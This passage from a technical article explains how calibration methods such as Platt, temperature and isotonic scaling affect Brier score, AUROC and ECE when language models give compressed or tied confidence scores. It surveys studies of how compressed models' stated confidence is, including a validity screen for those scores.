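These results depend only on which answers share a score, not on the raw numbers the model writes. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, illustrate this with two classifiers and eight cases. Both give 0.9 to the first four cases. For the remaining four, the first classifier gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.4. Their Brier scores, halved to match the one-number form used here, are 0.25 and 0.235. After calibration both scores are 0.219, because the classifiers sort the cases into the same two groups.

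The limit assumes that the analyst knows the accuracy at each level and can use any map at all. A fitted curve may fall short of it even with unlimited labelled data. Fitting both standard methods to the log-odds of the three score sets gives these Brier scores:

| Score set | Raw | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After ideal calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.166 |
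| B | 0.261 | 0.203 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| C | 0.273 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Platt scaling turns the scores in A into 97, 86, 70, 55 and 42, which are close to the true accuracies. Its slope is 2.24, so it stretches the narrow range of log-odds. Temperature scaling gives 78, 74, 72, 70 and 69. To bring the average down from 97, it has to flatten scores that were already too close together. This preserves the order, and therefore AUROC, but most of the order's potential benefit to the Brier score is lost. For compressed scores without ties, this is a strong reason to prefer Platt scaling.

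### The Murphy decomposition

The raw Brier scores rank the three elicitation procedures in the wrong order. Procedure A has the worst raw score but the best score after calibration. The decomposition from the earlier ten-answer example explains why, and it follows from the formula above in one more step.

Let w be the share of answers at a given level, c their accuracy and a the overall accuracy. The average of c² equals a² plus the variance of c, so the average of c(1 − c) equals a(1 − a) minus that variance. Putting this into the formula for the squared error gives

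Brier score = Σ w(q − c)² − Σ w(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three parts are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) introduced this form for weather forecasts and described uncertainty as the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the overall observed frequencies. Murphy had published a two-part version a year earlier, and its second part was also called resolution. That older quantity, now usually called refinement loss, is the average of c(1 − c), the part of the score that remains after ideal calibration. Readers of the early literature need to check which resolution a paper means, because a good forecast scores high on the new one and low on the old one.

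| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.063 |
| Resolution | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.277 | 0.261 | 0.273 |
| Brier score after ideal calibration | 0.166 | 0.179 | 0.210 |
| AUROC before and after | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

A has the worst reliability because its scores average 97%, against 94% for B and 95% for C, and because it gives the weakest group 95%. Ideal calibration removes the reliability term entirely but cannot increase resolution, which is highest for A. The raw scores already put the levels in the right order, so the ideal map is increasing and AUROC stays the same in all three columns.

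Much of A's reliability term comes from overconfidence across all scores. Kull and Flach separate out this part, which they call adjustment loss, and prove that adding a constant to every score so that the average score equals the overall accuracy always lowers the Brier score. For A, the constant is −27 points, which lowers the Brier score from 0.277 to 0.204. The analyst needs to know only the overall accuracy to choose the constant.

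These results also hold for other *strictly proper* scoring rules besides squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability, as with the Brier score and log loss. In 1983, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended the two-part decomposition to every strictly proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, then proved the three-part version for any finite number of outcomes.

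Bröcker calls one forecast *sufficient* for another if a forecaster who has only the first can imitate the statistical behaviour of the second, if necessary by adding randomness. A is sufficient for B because anyone with A's scores can produce B by replacing 96 to 99 with 95, and 95 with 90, but nobody can produce A from B. Bröcker proved that if one forecast is sufficient for another, it has at least as much resolution. He also proved that, of all the forecasts derivable from a given score, the one that gives the accuracy at each score level has the best expected result.

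He also warned that, before calibration, the more informative forecast is not guaranteed to score better, because its poor reliability can outweigh its extra resolution. A researcher who chooses an elicitation prompt by its raw Brier score would therefore pick B here, although A is the better choice if labelled answers are available for calibration. Foster and Hart draw a similar conclusion about human forecasters in *Calibeating*. They argue that a small calibration error is no evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can always make that error arbitrarily small, and that expertise lies in how well the forecasts sort the cases.

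### Grouping loss inside a single score

Resolution measures how much better a score is than no score, but it is often more useful to know how much worse the score is than it could have been. Kull and Flach define *grouping loss* as the loss from a model giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases at the same score level, averaged over the levels.

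In B, the answers at 95 have true accuracies of 95%, 85%, 75% and 60%, around a mean of 78.75%. Their variance is 0.0167, and they make up 80% of all answers, so the grouping loss is 0.013. This is exactly the difference between B and A after ideal calibration, 0.179 against 0.166. In C, the grouping loss is 0.044, which equals all the resolution that A has. The full Brier score is then

Brier score = reliability + grouping loss + irreducible loss

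For B this gives 0.082 + 0.013 + 0.166 = 0.261. The irreducible loss remains even when every answer gets its true probability, because an answer that is 60% likely to be correct will still turn out either right or wrong. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the same three terms for every proper loss and conclude that post-hoc calibration can lower only the first. Lowering the grouping loss requires a score that retains more information about the case.

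No calibration measure detects grouping loss, because errors in opposite directions cancel at each confidence level. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of patients. If half are certain to have cancer and the other half have a 20% risk, the group average matches the predicted 60%, but that figure is wrong for every patient.

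Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability for a single case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed that a lower bound can be found by dividing the cases with the same score by another feature and comparing the accuracies of the parts. For a language model, the feature might be the subject of the question. If answers at a stated 95% are right 90% of the time in history and 60% of the time in chemistry, the shared score conceals a real difference in accuracy. In score set C, a feature that separates only group 5 from the rest would reveal a grouping loss of 0.031 out of the full 0.044. The remaining 0.013 lies within the first four groups, and detecting it would take a finer division. Small samples inflate the estimate because the accuracies of the parts also differ by chance, so the method includes a correction for this.

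The size of the grouping loss depends on what information the analyst chooses to count. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) describes it as the gap between the observable information and the information the calibration uses. A has a grouping loss of zero only because the example assumes that nothing distinguishes the answers within a group. If a second signal could split group 4 into answers that are 90% and 30% likely to be correct, A would have a grouping loss too, and the irreducible loss would be smaller by the same amount.

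### The data-processing inequality

The general form of the argument comes from information theory. The mutual information I(Y; S) measures how much knowing the score S reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, Y. If the score is useless, it is zero. The data-processing inequality states that for every function g,

I(Y; g(S)) ≤ I(Y; S)

The proof calculates the information that S and g(S) together contain about Y in two ways. The first starts with I(Y; S) and adds nothing for g(S), because anyone who knows S can calculate g(S). The second starts with I(Y; g(S)) and adds whatever further information S provides, which is never negative. Both totals are the same, so I(Y; g(S)) cannot exceed I(Y; S). I(Y; g(S)) equals I(Y; S) exactly when S adds nothing to g(S), as when g never gives two different scores the same value.

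An overall accuracy of 70% leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about whether each answer is correct. The scores in A remove 0.159 bits of that uncertainty, those in B remove 0.097 bits, and those in C remove none. A calibration map applied to B can preserve or reduce the 0.097 bits but cannot increase them. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the 0.061-bit gap between A and B is B's grouping loss, measured with log loss instead of the Brier score.

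The inequality also holds when g adds random noise, so breaking ties at random cannot add information. But the inequality alone does not guarantee that order is preserved. A map that reverses the order of the scores keeps all the information but changes an AUROC of 0.776 to 0.224, so the result about rankings needs the stricter condition that the map is increasing. The inequality applies only if g uses no information beyond the score. The proof therefore does not limit a procedure that also uses the question, the token probabilities or further samples.

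### A ceiling on AUROC when many answers share the top score

For saturated scores, two easily counted numbers are enough to limit AUROC. Let s_c be the share of correct answers that have the highest score and s_i the share of incorrect answers that have it. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random:

1. With probability 1 − s_i, the incorrect answer is below the top. At best, the correct answer always outranks it, which contributes 1 − s_i.
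2. With probability s_i, the incorrect answer is at the top. The correct answer cannot outrank it. It ties with probability s_c and counts one half, which contributes s_i·s_c/2. Otherwise it loses and contributes nothing.

Therefore

AUROC ≤ 1 − s_i + s_i·s_c/2

If a model gives its top score to 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its incorrect ones, AUROC cannot exceed 0.53, even if the remaining answers are perfectly ordered. In B, 90% of correct answers and 57% of incorrect ones score 95, which puts the ceiling at 0.688. The actual AUROC is lower, at 0.667, because the answers that score 90 also include both correct and incorrect ones. In C, every answer gets the top score, so the ceiling is 0.5.

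Most of the loss in AUROC comes from incorrect answers that receive the top score. Even if every correct answer has the top score, AUROC can reach 0.8 only if no more than 40% of the errors share it. If only correct answers have the top score, they cause no loss, so a tall bar at 100 in a histogram does not prove that a score is useless. An analyst has to count the correct and incorrect answers in that bar separately.

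Temperature and Platt scaling apply increasing maps, which keep the top score at the top, so the ceiling still applies. A map that reverses part of the order could move the top score down the ranking, but the answers with that score would still be tied with each other. Those ties alone limit AUROC to at most 1 − s_i·s_c/2 for any function of the score. For the model with shares of 95% and 90%, this limit is 0.57.

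### A floor under ECE for temperature scaling

Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5. Shen uses this to prove the lower bound mentioned earlier, that ECE stays above 0.5 − accuracy when every raw score is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5.

ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel, and ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Average confidence stays above 0.5 at every temperature, so this gap, and therefore ECE, must be larger than 0.5 − accuracy.

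Suppose the model in the example is given harder questions and its accuracy drops to 40%, but it still gives the scores in A. At a temperature of 100, these scores all lie between 50.7% and 51.1%, and ECE is still about 0.11. Raising the temperature further brings ECE closer to 0.10 but never below it.

Unlike the limits on Brier score and AUROC, this floor comes from the choice of one family of maps, not from ties, so an analyst can remove it by switching to Platt scaling. Shen found several small models whose ECE after temperature scaling was within one percentage point of the floor, but this is not evidence that their scores had lost information.

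### How isotonic regression adds ties of its own

Isotonic regression can map different raw scores to the same output, so the invariance proof does not fully cover it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore state that AUROC is invariant under non-decreasing maps only "up to tie-handling conventions".

The ties come from reversals in the labelled sample. Suppose the calibration data contain 20 answers scored 97 and 20 scored 96, with true accuracies of 75% and 60%. By chance, 13 of the answers scored 97 and 14 of those scored 96 are correct. The observed accuracies, 65% and 70%, are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools the two scores at 27/40 = 67.5%. It cannot give the higher score a lower output, so separating the two would mean raising the output for 97 and lowering the output for 96, which would move both further from the observed accuracies.

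With 20 answers at each score, the sample accuracies are equal or reversed about one time in five. With 200 at each, this happens less than once in a thousand samples. One such merger has little effect. If the map is otherwise ideal, A's AUROC falls from 0.776 to 0.762, and its Brier score rises from 0.166 to 0.168. Many mergers can leave an operator with far fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five on average. Merging two levels can also raise AUROC if their raw order was wrong.

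Histogram binning can do much worse on compressed scores. With ten bins of equal width, all five scores in A fall between 90 and 100, so the map changes them all to 70%. A then has the same AUROC (0.5) and Brier score (0.210) as C, because binning has turned compression without ties into saturation. Five bins with equal numbers of answers would avoid this in the example because they would match the five groups exactly.

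An operator who keeps the raw scores can undo ties that a calibration map adds. The operator can use the calibrated value as the probability and the raw score to choose which of two tied answers goes to a human reviewer first. This doesn't work for ties that the model produced, because there is no earlier score to use.

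## When processing after the fact does change the ranking

The proof of AUROC invariance covers increasing functions of a single score. Much of what researchers call calibration works differently, such as applying a temperature to a whole vector of logits or fitting a separate map for each subject. These methods can change AUROC, and whether the change is useful depends on where the new ranking comes from.

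### One temperature for three or more classes

When a model chooses among several options, its confidence score is usually the probability of the chosen option. Dividing all the logits by one temperature doesn't change which option is chosen, but it can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. Suppose the logits are 3, 2 and −10 for answer P, and 3, 1 and 1 for answer Q. At a temperature of 1, P has a confidence of about 0.73 and Q about 0.79, but at a temperature of 2, P has about 0.62 and Q about 0.58.

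| Temperature | Confidence in P | Confidence in Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The order flips at a temperature of about 1.44. To see why, write the confidence in terms of the distances d from the top logit to each of the others:

confidence = 1/(1 + Σ e^(−d/T))

At low temperatures, the nearest rival dominates the sum of e^(−d/T) over rivals. P's nearest rival is 1 away and Q's are 2 away, so Q gets the higher confidence. At high temperatures, e^(−d/T) is close to 1 − d/T, so the ranking depends on the total distance to all rivals. This is 14 for P and 4 for Q, so P gets the higher confidence. With two classes, each answer has only one distance, so the answer with the larger distance is more confident at every temperature and the ranking cannot change.

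The new order comes from the logits of the options the model didn't choose. If an analyst had saved only the two confidence scores, 0.73 and 0.79, applying a temperature of 4 to their log-odds would give 0.56 and 0.58, which keeps the original order. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't change the ranking when the model states only a single confidence for each answer, but it can when the model writes out a probability for every label.

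The new order is not necessarily better, because the temperature with the lowest log loss may not be the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones. For selective prediction, an analyst can compute the area under the risk-coverage curve on labelled data at a range of temperatures and choose the temperature with the smallest area.

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of answers substantially when there are many options. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, fitted temperatures to Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. For questions with twelve options, the best fit raised the published probabilities to the power 1/4.2 and renormalized them. Take a hypothetical answer at 99%, with the last 1% spread evenly over eleven rivals, and another at 95%, with the other 5% on a single rival.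 The fitted temperature lowers the first to 32% and the second to 67%, reversing their order. Khan and Misri write that temperature scaling leaves the order within each group of questions unchanged, but this strictly holds only for questions with two options. Yet they describe the plot of scores before and after scaling as a cloud instead of a curve, because the result depends on the whole list of probabilities.

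*Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* gives each prediction its own temperature. A small neural network, with two hidden layers of five nodes, takes the ten largest logits in descending order and outputs the temperature to divide them by. Two answers with equal confidence can therefore get different temperatures and end up with different confidence scores. For one network that sorted images into 100 classes, ECE fell from 13.0% to 3.6% with a single temperature and to 0.8% with individual ones. These results measure calibration, so they don't show whether the new order would help an operator remove more errors.

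### Scores that rank backwards

If higher scores go with lower accuracy, Platt scaling corrects this by fitting a negative slope a, which reverses the scale. Suppose the five groups of answers from the previous section had received the scores of set A in reverse, with 99 for the group that is right 35% of the time and 95 for the group that is right 95% of the time. AUROC would be 0.224, and Platt scaling would restore it to 0.776, because a strictly decreasing map reverses the order of every pair.

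Temperature scaling can't reverse the ranking, because the temperature is positive. With isotonic regression, every neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, so the method pools all five groups into one step at 70%, with an AUROC of 0.50. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) notes that the beta calibration curve is increasing if its parameters a and b are both at least zero. If the fit allows either to be negative, the curve can rise and then fall.

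A non-monotonic mapping is useful when only part of the order is wrong. Suppose a model uses three confidence values equally often, and its answers are right 70% of the time at 100, 90% at 90, and 50% at 80. The raw AUROC is 0.61. Replacing each value with its observed accuracy ranks 90 above 100 and raises AUROC to 0.71, the most that any function of this score can reach. Isotonic regression cannot reverse their order, so it pools 100 and 90 at 80%. This still raises AUROC to 0.66, because tying the two values is better than ranking them in the wrong order.

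In this case the score already separates the groups, and the labelled answers show which group is more accurate. Answers with the same score still can't be separated. There must also be enough labels to show that the inversion is real. The difference between 70% and 90% accuracy is only about 1.6 standard errors with 20 answers at each score, compared with about 3.7 with 100. With only 20, an analyst who allows the calibration map to reverse the order of scores will often introduce a false ranking.

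Sun and colleagues measured a backwards score, though it was not a confidence in a final answer. They asked language models sub-questions about pairs of sentences, including whether one sentence entails the other, and used the scores to detect pairs *without* entailment. The entailment score, read naively, gave the right class only 26% of the time. The logistic regression fitted for GPT-4o-mini gave it a weight of −2.71, one of the largest in size. The score was backwards because of how the researchers had defined the classes. A negative slope for an ordinary confidence score is more surprising, and the first thing to check is whether someone has mislabelled the answers or used the probability of the wrong class.

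### Separate maps for separate groups

Suppose a model answers equally many questions in two domains and gives every answer a confidence of 95. It is right 90% of the time in the first domain and 50% of the time in the second. One map for all the answers changes every 95 to 70 and leaves AUROC at 0.50. A separate map for each domain gives 90 to every answer in the first and 50 to every answer in the second. Now take one correct and one incorrect answer at random:

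1. With probability (0.9 × 0.5)/(1.4 × 0.6) = 0.54, the correct answer comes from the first domain and the incorrect one from the second. The correct answer has the higher score.
2. With probability (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5)/0.84 = 0.40, both come from the same domain. They tie, which contributes 0.20.
3. Otherwise the correct answer comes from the second domain and loses.

AUROC is therefore 0.74, and the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. None of this improvement came from the model's confidence, which was the same for every answer. A table of each domain's accuracy would rank the answers equally well.

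An operator who knows the domain of each new question still benefits, because they can accept only answers in the first domain, for a coverage of 50% at a risk of 10%. The raw score allowed only full coverage at a risk of 30%. Within each domain, however, AUROC remains 0.50, so a user who asks questions only in the second domain gets a calibrated confidence of 50% but no help in finding the errors.

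Pooled AUROC mixes these two kinds of success. The problem is familiar in medicine, where patients from different studies respond to treatment at different rates. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) calculates AUROC within each group of patients before combining the results, because a pooled AUROC could reward a model for telling the groups apart. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) shows that which of two confidence scores looks better can depend on the mix. In its examples, one score beat another on each of four tasks but lost on some mixtures of them. However, two of the three illustrated examples changed sign when the study marked correctness differently. Fitting a strictly increasing map for each group left all 140 within-task AUROCs unchanged. Anyone who reports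 a better AUROC after calibration by group should therefore also report the AUROCs within each group.

Khan and Misri's tutorial on Laya measured how separate maps change a real model's risk-coverage curve. They grouped 1,065 synthetic questions by type and number of options. On questions with twelve options, the model's average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 72%. On those with three to five options, its confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 69%. The raw scores therefore ranked nearly all the twelve-option answers at the top, although they were hardly more accurate. The two groups needed opposite corrections, and using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Using one temperature per group lowered it to 0.039 and reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.182 to 0.137.

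Khan and Misri also tried three ways to hold the error rate at 10%. They chose each threshold on four fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Coverage | Error rate | Error rate, twelve options |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the raw scores | 6.9% | 13.0% | 13% |
| One threshold after calibration by group | 46.3% | 10.5% | 15% |
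| A separate threshold for each group, raw scores | 45.4% | 10.3% | 12% |

The last two rules perform almost equally well because calibrating by group is a way to choose a raw threshold for each group. If the map for each group is increasing, a single threshold of 0.8 on the calibrated scale sets both raw thresholds together. Nearly all of the extra coverage came from knowing which group a question belongs to, and little can have come from the reordering inside the twelve-option group that a temperature also allows. The error rate among accepted twelve-option answers was at least 12% under every rule, because many of the wrong answers in that group had very high confidence.

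These results are from one small model, and a larger language model wrote and labelled the questions. They also depend on new questions resembling those used to fit the temperatures. Averaged over the groups, ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.073 when Khan and Misri split the questions at random, but only to 0.099 when they applied the temperatures to a whole set of questions left out of the fitting.

Choosing the groups requires judgement. Within the group with three to five options, the model was underconfident by 22 points on Japanese text and overconfident by 15 points on Arabic, so dividing by language would have revealed further differences. *Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as every language and every question type at once. A map that achieves this must use group membership as well as the score, so the invariance proof does not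 cover it, just as it does not cover any other map with added inputs. Each additional group also needs enough labelled answers of its own.

### Local Platt scaling for code revisions

The simplest way to avoid defining the groups by hand is to add a feature x, such as the length of the answer, to Platt's formula and fit σ(a·s + c·x + b). Two answers with the same score s then get different calibrated probabilities if they differ in x. In the example with two domains, x can be 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the fitted c is 2.20, the difference in log-odds between 90% and 50%.

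Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, used a clustering algorithm to find the groups. They studied models that repair bugs, patch security holes and revise code in response to reviewers' comments. Earlier work on bug repair had fitted one Platt curve to scores based on all the tokens in the answer, which gave nearly every repair the same confidence. Lin and colleagues suspected that most tokens in a revision copy existing code, and that different kinds of revision need different confidence corrections.

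Their method, called local Platt scaling, works as follows:

1. A separate model turns the text of each task and its answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A second algorithm reduces the list to 20 numbers.
2. The researchers append the raw confidence score to these numbers and group the labelled examples into clusters.
3. They fit a separate Platt curve for each cluster.
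4. A new revision gets the curve of the cluster its nearest labelled neighbour belongs to. If that neighbour is an outlier, the revision gets either the global curve or its raw score, whichever option the researchers have selected.

The new order comes from the content of the task and the answer, as represented in the embedding. Because the raw score also helps determine the cluster, two similar revisions with slightly different raw scores may be calibrated with different curves, and the one with the higher raw score can end up with the lower calibrated score. This makes local Platt scaling more flexible than separate maps for fixed domains, and it means AUROC within a domain can change.

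Lin and colleagues compared local and global scaling on 14 open models, with between 1,615 and 1,917 labelled examples per task. Local scaling gave better calibration, mostly for revisions in response to reviewers' comments and less so for the other two tasks. Changing the score also helped. The best of the five scores they tried was the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in the answer, which fits the idea that a single wrong edit can spoil a repair.

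This evidence about ranking is indirect, because the main measures were ECE, the Brier score and how many of ten equal confidence intervals contained at least one answer. If the scores occupy more intervals, they are no longer nearly identical, but the added spread is useful only if answers in the higher intervals are more accurate. A lower Brier score would support that, while a lower ECE alone would not.

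### Stored decimals and fixed thresholds

A system may compute a probability to many digits but store only four decimal places and let the operator choose from a fixed list of thresholds. Temperature scaling before the rounding can then preserve differences that rounding would erase. For example, 0.99996 and 0.99999 both round to 1.0000. Their log-odds are 10.1 and 11.5, and a temperature of 4 turns them into probabilities of 0.926 and 0.947, which still differ when rounded to two decimal places.

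Sun and colleagues measured the effect with token probabilities for "yes" and "no". Between 65% and 94% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99. They rounded to four decimals when counting distinct values and allowed 200 equally spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, about 0.005 apart. With this spacing, practically all answers above 0.995 pass or fail together. A temperature of 4 would spread those answers between 0.79 and 1, a range that contains about forty thresholds.

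For GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers the system could accept at an error rate of at most 5% rose from 0–5% to 63–75%, depending on the dataset. With exact thresholds, there was no gain. The unrounded scores already contained the ranking, and an operator could have used it by setting a threshold at, say, 0.99997. The figures are a best case because the researchers picked the best threshold on the test data. They could run this comparison for only two of their nine models because token probabilities were unavailable for the others.

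If the system rounds before calibrating, both example scores enter the calibration map as 1.0000 and come out equal. This can also happen without deliberate rounding, because 32-bit arithmetic turns a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 into exactly 1. Storing log-probabilities or logits avoids the problem. Laya's logs held four decimals, and 99% of the twelve-option questions had at least one option recorded as exactly zero. Khan and Misri had to replace those zeros before taking logarithms, and the fitted temperature depended on the replacement value. It was 4.20 with 10⁻⁹ and 2.25 with 0.00005.

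Rounding scores after calibration can also erase their ranking. At a temperature of 100, a system that stores whole percentages would record all five scores of set A as 51%.

### Pooled cross-validation folds

When labelled answers are scarce, analysts often use cross-validation. They divide the answers into folds, calibrate each fold with a map fitted on all the others, and then calculate AUROC over all the calibrated scores together. Even if every map is increasing, the pooled scores come from several maps, so scores from different folds are no longer on the same scale.

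Calibrating each fold with a map fitted on the other can change the ranking even when all the raw scores are the same. Suppose ten answers all have a confidence of 95. The first fold contains five of them, four correct, and the second contains the other five, two correct. The map fitted on the second fold assigns 40% to the answers in the first, and the map fitted on the first assigns 80% to the answers in the second, so the more accurate fold gets the lower score. Of the 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher score in 2, the lower score in 12 and the same score in 10. Counting ties as half, AUROC falls from 0.50 for the raw scores to 7/24 = 0.29, without any new information about the answers.

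The estimate is too low because removing a fold with many correct answers lowers the average accuracy of the remaining answers. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports the same strong negative bias for pooled cross-validation in general, in experiments on synthetic and real data, and calls pooling very risky for estimating AUROC.

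In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) asked language models to estimate whether a store of personal records covered a question, then calibrated the scores for 588 questions about forty synthetic users, leaving out one user at a time. When the model saw only the question and no description of the store, the raw scores ranked the questions no better than chance, at 0.4946. After calibration, the same statistic for the pooled scores was 0.2572. Mullick and Tüzün attribute the drop to mixing forty calibration maps, each of which they had confirmed was monotone.

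Fitting each fold's map on that fold's own labels is the opposite mistake, and it makes a useless score look good. In the ten-answer example, answers in the first fold would get a confidence of 80%, those in the second would get 40%, and AUROC would be 17/24 = 0.71. The arithmetic is the same as for calibration by domain, but an operator can recognize the domain of a new question, whereas a random fold assignment carries no information about new answers.

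The distortion is small when the maps hardly differ, as with large folds and a one-parameter method, and it is easy to avoid. A strictly increasing map doesn't change AUROC within a fold, so the analyst can simply use the AUROC of the raw scores. For other maps, the analyst can compute AUROC within each fold and average the results, provided every fold contains both correct and incorrect answers. If some folds are too small for that, the analyst can use leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one correct and one incorrect answer at a time and compares only those two, so both scores come from the same map.

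## How compressed the scores of language models are

Researchers studying compression in language models' scores have mostly measured how much of the scale a model uses. They agree that models use little of it, but these measurements don't always show how many answers have the same score.

### Scores between 80 and 100

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asked five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for answers and confidence scores on eight sets of questions about arithmetic, law, common sense and other subjects. Most scores were between 80% and 100%, and they were usually multiples of five. Average AUROC ranged from 0.51 for GPT-3 to 0.63 for GPT-4, so most models' scores were little better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

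GPT-4 had a low ECE on school arithmetic problems even though its confidence scores did not discriminate between right and wrong answers. When it reasoned step by step, it solved 93.6% of the problems and gave every answer a confidence of 100%, so its ECE was 0.064.

These models are now obsolete, but scores still cluster at the top of the scale. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 13,121 of 15,000 scores were 90 or above. It also tested two other formats for asking about confidence and found only weak correlations between formats, including one that was slightly negative (−0.07). A model's score for an answer therefore depends heavily on how the researcher asks for it.

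### Seven small models and a validity screen

The claim that rescaling cannot recover "what was never emitted" comes from Cacioli's April 2026 study, which tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They were two versions of Llama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 524 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and stated its confidence as a percentage after each answer. Cacioli used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and publicly registered the hypotheses and thresholds in advance.

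On average, 91.7% of a model's readable scores were 95 or higher, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Cacioli had predicted an average above 60%. The models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly, so they were also badly overconfident.

Cacioli then applied a validity screen, an idea from personality testing. If someone answers "true" to every item on a questionnaire, a psychologist discards the profile instead of interpreting it. The screen for confidence scores works as follows:

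1. Count every confidence of 50% or more as high and every lower one as low. Then count the correct and incorrect answers in each category.
2. If the model used fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of its answers fall in one category, classify the scores as Invalid and stop.
3. If any of the four counts is below five, report insufficient data.
4. If at least half of the correct answers have low confidence, classify the scores as Invalid.
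5. If at least 95% of the incorrect answers have high confidence, classify the scores as Invalid.
6. If low confidence is more common among correct answers than among incorrect ones, by more than five percentage points, classify the scores as Invalid.
7. If the scores cross none of these thresholds, classify them as Valid.

Steps 4 to 6 also require a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out chance. If a score crosses a threshold but the interval is too wide, the verdict is Indeterminate.

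All seven models failed at step 2 because more than 95% of their scores were 50 or higher. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 gave no scores below 50.

### What the verdict depends on

The seven models had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683. A constant score has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, so none of the models gave the same number every time. Cacioli's statement about Llama 3 and Gemma 2, "The confidence output was a constant", is true only after the screen reduces each score to high or low.

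Cacioli attributes the remaining discrimination to the 3% to 13% of answers below the ceiling. This may only partly explain it, because the ceiling includes every score from 95 to 100, within which scores can still differ. The figure of 91.7% therefore measures how compressed the scores are but not how many are tied.

If most of the scores at the ceiling really are equal, Cacioli's practical conclusion holds. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives 97% of its answers the same top score. Even if the other 3% are all wrong, withholding them lowers the error rate only from 30% to 28%. If 10% of answers scored below the top, withholding them could lower the error rate to 22% at best, which might be a useful improvement.

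The 50% cutoff is the most important part of the screen. Cacioli's hypothetical Model B, which gives 95% to correct answers and 60% to incorrect ones, would be Invalid at step 2 because all of its scores are above 50%, even though a threshold of 80% would remove every error. The screen tests whether 50% is a usable threshold for this model, not whether the scores contain information.

*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) presents a later, corrected version of the screen that makes this dependence explicit. It applies several cutoffs to the confidence scores of 33 models, including many of the largest, on up to 1,500 questions each from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The median model gave a confidence score of 90 or more to 91% of its answers.

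| Cut between low and high confidence | Verdict on the 33 models |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24 Invalid |
| 90 to 95 | 28 or 29 Valid |

The scores are the same in both rows. AUROC, which needs no cut, ranged from 0.498 to 0.806 and averaged 0.697. Some models failed completely. Gemma 3 1B wrote exactly 100 for 96% of the questions and had the lowest AUROC. Passing the screen at a high cut is not strong evidence either, because Gemma 3 12B passed at a cut of 95 with an AUROC of 0.505.

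The corrected screen no longer classifies scores as Invalid merely because nearly all of them fall in one category. It records a warning instead, because a model that is usually right will produce this pattern anyway. The new version's data do not include the seven small models. Most of them would probably still fail at a cutoff of 50, because between 94.9% and 100% of their incorrect answers had high confidence, but their results at cutoffs of 90 or 95 are unknown.

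In the correction, Cacioli also withdraws an earlier result that the April study cited as evidence that the screen predicts how useful a score will be. In that result, models with Invalid scores had a mean AUROC of 0.357 and those with Valid scores had a mean of 0.624. The AUROC came from the same answers as the verdict, and a scoring error had treated one model's refusals to answer as confident mistakes. In the data for the 33 models, software had also filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 answers by GPT-oss-120B because it could not find a number in the text. Anyone who measures compression should check that the model wrote the scores.

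### The prompt with ten categories

Cacioli's April study also tested whether words would work better than numbers for reporting confidence, using a second prompt with ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". None of the seven models passed the screen with this prompt, but most of them stopped answering the questions, so the test provides little evidence about confidence expressed in words.

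Accuracy fell below 5% for five models. The paper's abstract gives six, but its results list the DeepSeek distillation at 25.4%. Llama 3.1 remained at 65.2%, although Cacioli could read only 31% of its responses.

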